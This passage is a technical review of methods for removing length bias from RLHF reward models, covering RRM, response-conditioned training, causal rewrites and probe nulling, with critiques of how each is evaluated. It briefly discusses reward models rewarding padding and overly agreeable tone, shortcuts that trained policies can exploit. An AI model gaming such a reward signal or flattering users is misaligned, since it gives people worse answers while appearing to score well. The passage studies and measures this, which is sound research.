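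Liu and colleagues offer a proof that their augmented data remove the causal link from artefacts to preferences. The proof holds by construction for the new pairs. But the original pairs are still in the training set, and the chosen response is longer in about 60% of them. Length therefore still helps predict the preferred response when both responses are on topic, and a large language model can easily learn to check the topic first and use length only in that case.

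RRM did better than this worst case. In best-of-8 selection, where every candidate answered the real prompt, the average length of the selected responses fell by 42%. Liu and colleagues also planted an artefact by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the chosen responses in the training data. They then added the same words to some of the candidates in best-of-n selection, and RRM picked those candidates less often than an ordinary model trained on the same altered data. Both tests used on-topic responses, so they are much better evidence of a repair than a random-prompt test would have been.

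### Adding a word limit to the prompt

Cai and colleagues first tried a simpler recipe, based on an earlier method called LIFT. They added to the prompt a word limit that only one of the two responses met, and trained the model to prefer that response. They tested three variants on four models. Accuracy on the word-limit test, where ordinary models score close to 50%, rose to between 85% and 95%. On the length-balanced set it stayed between 50% and 63%, much as before.

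One variant replaced the question with the words "empty prompt" and kept only the limit. Accuracy on the word-limit test still reached 86% to 91%, so a model can learn to follow word limits without the question. Models trained with the simpler recipe learned to pass the test that resembled their training data, but they still gave higher scores to longer versions of the same answer.

The final method holds the response fixed and compares two prompts. For a chosen response y_w, the plain prompt x should score higher than x₁, the same prompt with a limit that y_w breaks. For a rejected response y_l, the prompt x₂, with a limit that y_l meets, should score higher than the plain prompt. The loss is

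loss = −log sigmoid(r(x, y_w) − r(x₁, y_w)) − λ log sigmoid(r(x₂, y_l) − r(x, y_l))

averaged over the data, where λ sets the weight of the second term. Cai and colleagues train on these comparisons together with the original preference pairs. The extra data cost very little, because a program only has to count words and write a suitable limit.

For example, suppose the chosen router answer has 90 words and the rejected one has 40. The chosen answer should score higher under the plain question than under the same question with a 50-word limit. The rejected answer should score higher with a 60-word limit than under the plain question. If the chosen answer scores 1.2 without the limit and 0.2 with it, the first term is 0.31. If the rejected answer scores 0.5 with its limit and 0.1 without it, the second term is 0.51. The method needs the second comparison, but it is somewhat arbitrary, since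 a 40-word answer doesn't really become better when the user sets a limit it already meets.

The ablations show why. When the model trains only on the comparisons for chosen responses, a limit in the prompt always means a lower score, so the model can learn to mark down any prompt that has a limit, whatever the response. Cai and colleagues observed that this model gave chosen responses lower scores under a limit even when they met it. Training with only the rejected half produced a similar bias. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, training on the chosen half alone gave 52.13% accuracy on the length-balanced set and 33.65% on the word-limit test, while the rejected half alone gave 58.51% and 37.18%. The word-limit scores are far enough below 50% that the models must have tended to pick the version that broke the limit, although the paper describes such scores as around 50%.

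With both halves, the method did much better on the length-balanced set. Cai and colleagues confirm the main result in the ICLR version, a rise from 55.59% to 72.44% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table also gives results for ODIN and R-DA, another debiasing method.

| Reward model built on | Ordinary | Response-conditioned | R-DA | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 65.57% | 81.70% | 75.14% | 76.22% |
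| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 59.31% | 73.07% | 66.34% | 67.55% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55.59% | 72.44% | 60.78% | 60.90% |
| Qwen2-1.5B-Base | 59.14% | 69.55% | 60.17% | 56.12% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 53.45% | 63.56% | 55.21% | 55.85% |

The size of the gain is less certain than it appears in the table. The ordinary models' accuracies for the six original base models are consistent with a test set of 376 or 372 pairs. Four of the six response-conditioned accuracies fit neither total but do fit 312, as do the word-limit results. The ordinary and response-conditioned columns may therefore come from different sets of pairs. If the response-conditioned Llama model had got all 64 missing pairs wrong, it would have 226 of 376 right, or 60.1%, which is still better than the ordinary model but no better than ODIN. This worst case is unlikely, and the gains are large and appear in every model, so the method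 probably works.

It is less clear why this works. The new loss doesn't directly penalise length bias. If we add 0.01 points per word to every reward, both scores of the chosen router answer rise by 0.9 and both scores of the rejected one by 0.4, so neither term of the loss changes. Any other bonus that depends only on the response also cancels out. The original preference pairs still favour a length bonus, because the longer response wins in most of them. Cai and colleagues think that learning about length explicitly keeps the model from using it implicitly. Another possibility is that the model has to recognise good responses to fit the new data, because in every comparison the chosen response breaks the limit and the rejected one meets it.

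Two other results support a real reduction in length bias. When Cai and colleagues scored three versions of the same answer at different lengths, the response-conditioned models' scores changed less than those of any other method. A model whose scores vary little in general would also look stable here, so the change should be compared with the model's typical margin. They also trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with PPO against three reward models of the same size. The average response length was 671 with the ordinary reward model, 343 with ODIN and 308 with the response-conditioned model. The resulting policies won 38.28%, 41.57% and 44.06% of comparisons against the starting model, respectively. All three rates are under 50%, so unless many comparisons were ties, none of the policies beat the starting model.

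### Rewriting the pairs a model gets wrong

Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, argue that earlier methods never vary length alone. Their method uses two kinds of rewrite to separate length from content. The first keeps the meaning and changes the length, for instance by adding filler, repeating sentences or cutting redundant ones. The second keeps the length and changes the content, for instance by removing details or substituting different information. A classifier checks whether the meaning has stayed the same. Responses are sorted into five length bins, and two in the same bin count as equally long. These bins are fairly coarse, especially for the longest responses.

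The rewrites first serve as a test. For each pair, Kim and colleagues compare several length-changed versions of either response with the other original response and compute

flip ratio = comparisons in which the winner changes / all comparisons

Three versions of each response give six comparisons. If the winner changes in four of them, the ratio is 0.67. A pair counts as length-biased if its ratio is above 0.5.

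The same rewrites then become training data. Suppose a reward model prefers a 90-word answer A to a 40-word answer B, but prefers B once A is cut to 40 words. The method adds a new pair that matches the shortened A with B and labels B as the chosen response. It also pairs A with an equally long version with worse content, and labels A as chosen. Kim and colleagues report that this reduced length bias in the rewards and led to more concise policies.

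Unlike the response-conditioned loss, these pairs act on length directly, but the quality of their new labels depends on how well the reward model compares answers of equal length. For example, a labeller may have preferred A because it warned that the reset would erase the Wi-Fi password, but the model might not give credit for the warning once the answer is short. Training on the new pair would then reinforce that error. Having people label a sample of these pairs would show how often this happens.

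A more recent approach, probe nulling, changes the finished model instead of its training data. Fein and colleagues find a direction in the model's internal state that tracks an unwanted feature and remove it before the model computes the score. In their mathematics test, this closed the accuracy gap caused by length without lowering baseline accuracy. The result doesn't show that the same direction represents useless length in essays or advice.

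Fixes for length bias can also leave other shortcuts in place. In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) name an overly agreeable tone as another cue that reward models overfit to. Swapping prompts catches a generally flattering tone, since that doesn't depend on the question. It is less suited to catching a response that agrees with a user's mistaken claim, because replacing the prompt removes the claim.

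### Which tests are still independent

Holding out some of the pairs doesn't solve the problem. If a model has trained on a million swapped prompts, testing it on new ones shows only whether it has learned to handle swaps. It could pass by checking whether the response matches the prompt's topic and still have a length bias. Evidence that the bias is gone has to come from a kind of edit that wasn't used in training.

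| Repair | Test that resembles the training data | More independent tests |
|---|---|---|
| RRM | Random prompts | Rewrites at several lengths |
| Response-conditioned model | Word limits | Random prompts, rewrites at several lengths |
| Kim and colleagues | Rewrites at several lengths | Empty and random prompts |
| Probe nulling | Concise and wordy solutions to similar problems | Rewrites on other topics, random prompts |

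None of the results above for repaired models comes from an empty-prompt, random-prompt or shuffled-token set. Liu and colleagues' main experiments use RewardBench, policies and the planted phrase. Cai and colleagues report their two prompt controls for the ordinary models, to motivate their method, and evaluate the repaired models mainly on rewritten responses and word limits. Kim and colleagues' flip test changes the responses and keeps the prompt.

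The controls would be easy to rerun, but the meaning of the results would depend on the repair. RRM's consistency should drop to 50% on random prompts, because its training data call for ties there. An empty prompt would be a better test because no response can be off-topic. If RRM still scored the longer response higher in most pairs without a prompt, its training probably taught it to detect mismatches without removing its length bias.

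The random-prompt result is hard to predict for the response-conditioned model. Its training teaches it to account for word limits but adds no new incentive to check whether a response answers the question. Even with a much weaker length bias, the model could still pick the same response in 85% of pairs under a wrong prompt, because of fluency or tone. High consistency therefore wouldn't show that the training had failed to reduce length bias, so a researcher should also compare how often the longer response wins before and after training.

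None of the four repairs trains on the shuffled-token set, but the result would be hard to interpret. Training on more varied data may change how a model scores nonsense, and that change alone could explain a smaller preference for the longer shuffled text.

### Overcorrection

Fein and colleagues cite earlier findings that methods for separating length from quality often overcorrect and hurt later performance. The clearest current examples are the four newer reward models that gave lower scores to wordy mathematics solutions, probably a side effect of how their makers selected the training data.

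ODIN may be another example. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the policy trained with it wrote the shortest responses. Its length-controlled win rate was well above the ordinary policy's, but its raw win rate was lower, 37.13% against 41.07%. A judge biased toward long answers would produce this pattern even if the shorter answers were just as good. But the RRM policy, whose responses were about 10% longer than ODIN's, improved on both measures, so training with ODIN may have removed some useful detail.

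RRM's training data also lean slightly towards brevity. Chosen responses were longer on average than rejected ones in the ordinary training set, but are shorter in the augmented one. The filter is a likely reason, because it kept pairs that the ordinary model judged badly. If that model favoured length, many of these would be pairs in which it scored a long off-topic response above a short on-topic one. The shorter chosen responses help to cancel the old bias, but nothing in the procedure ensures that the correction is the right size.

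Overall accuracy on a length-balanced set can't reveal overcorrection, because a preference for shorter responses lowers accuracy as much as an equally strong preference for longer ones. Measuring accuracy separately on pairs where the chosen response is longer and pairs where it is shorter would show the direction of any remaining bias.

A repair may remove a model's overall preference for either length but make the model worse at recognising useful detail. Suppose the three router answers scored 1.0 (short), 1.4 (padded) and 1.9 (with the password warning) before a repair. A good repair might change these scores to 1.0, 1.0 and 1.5, which removes the reward for padding and keeps the 0.5 points for the warning. A worse repair might change them to 1.0, 0.9 and 1.0. This also removes the reward for padding, but the warning now adds only 0.1 points over padding of the same length, and the model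 no longer prefers the answer with the warning to the short one.

The right amount of correction also depends on the prompt. Zhao and colleagues note that users sometimes ask for longer and more detailed responses, and a repair that suppresses length equally everywhere does the most harm on those prompts. The response-conditioned method has an advantage here because it tries to teach the model when length matters rather than to ignore length. A researcher can check any repair by scoring the same two responses under a prompt that asks for a detailed answer and one that asks for a brief answer, then measuring how much the margin between the responses changes from one prompt to the other. If the margin changes less after the repair than before it, the model has lost some of its ability to favor the length the user asked for.
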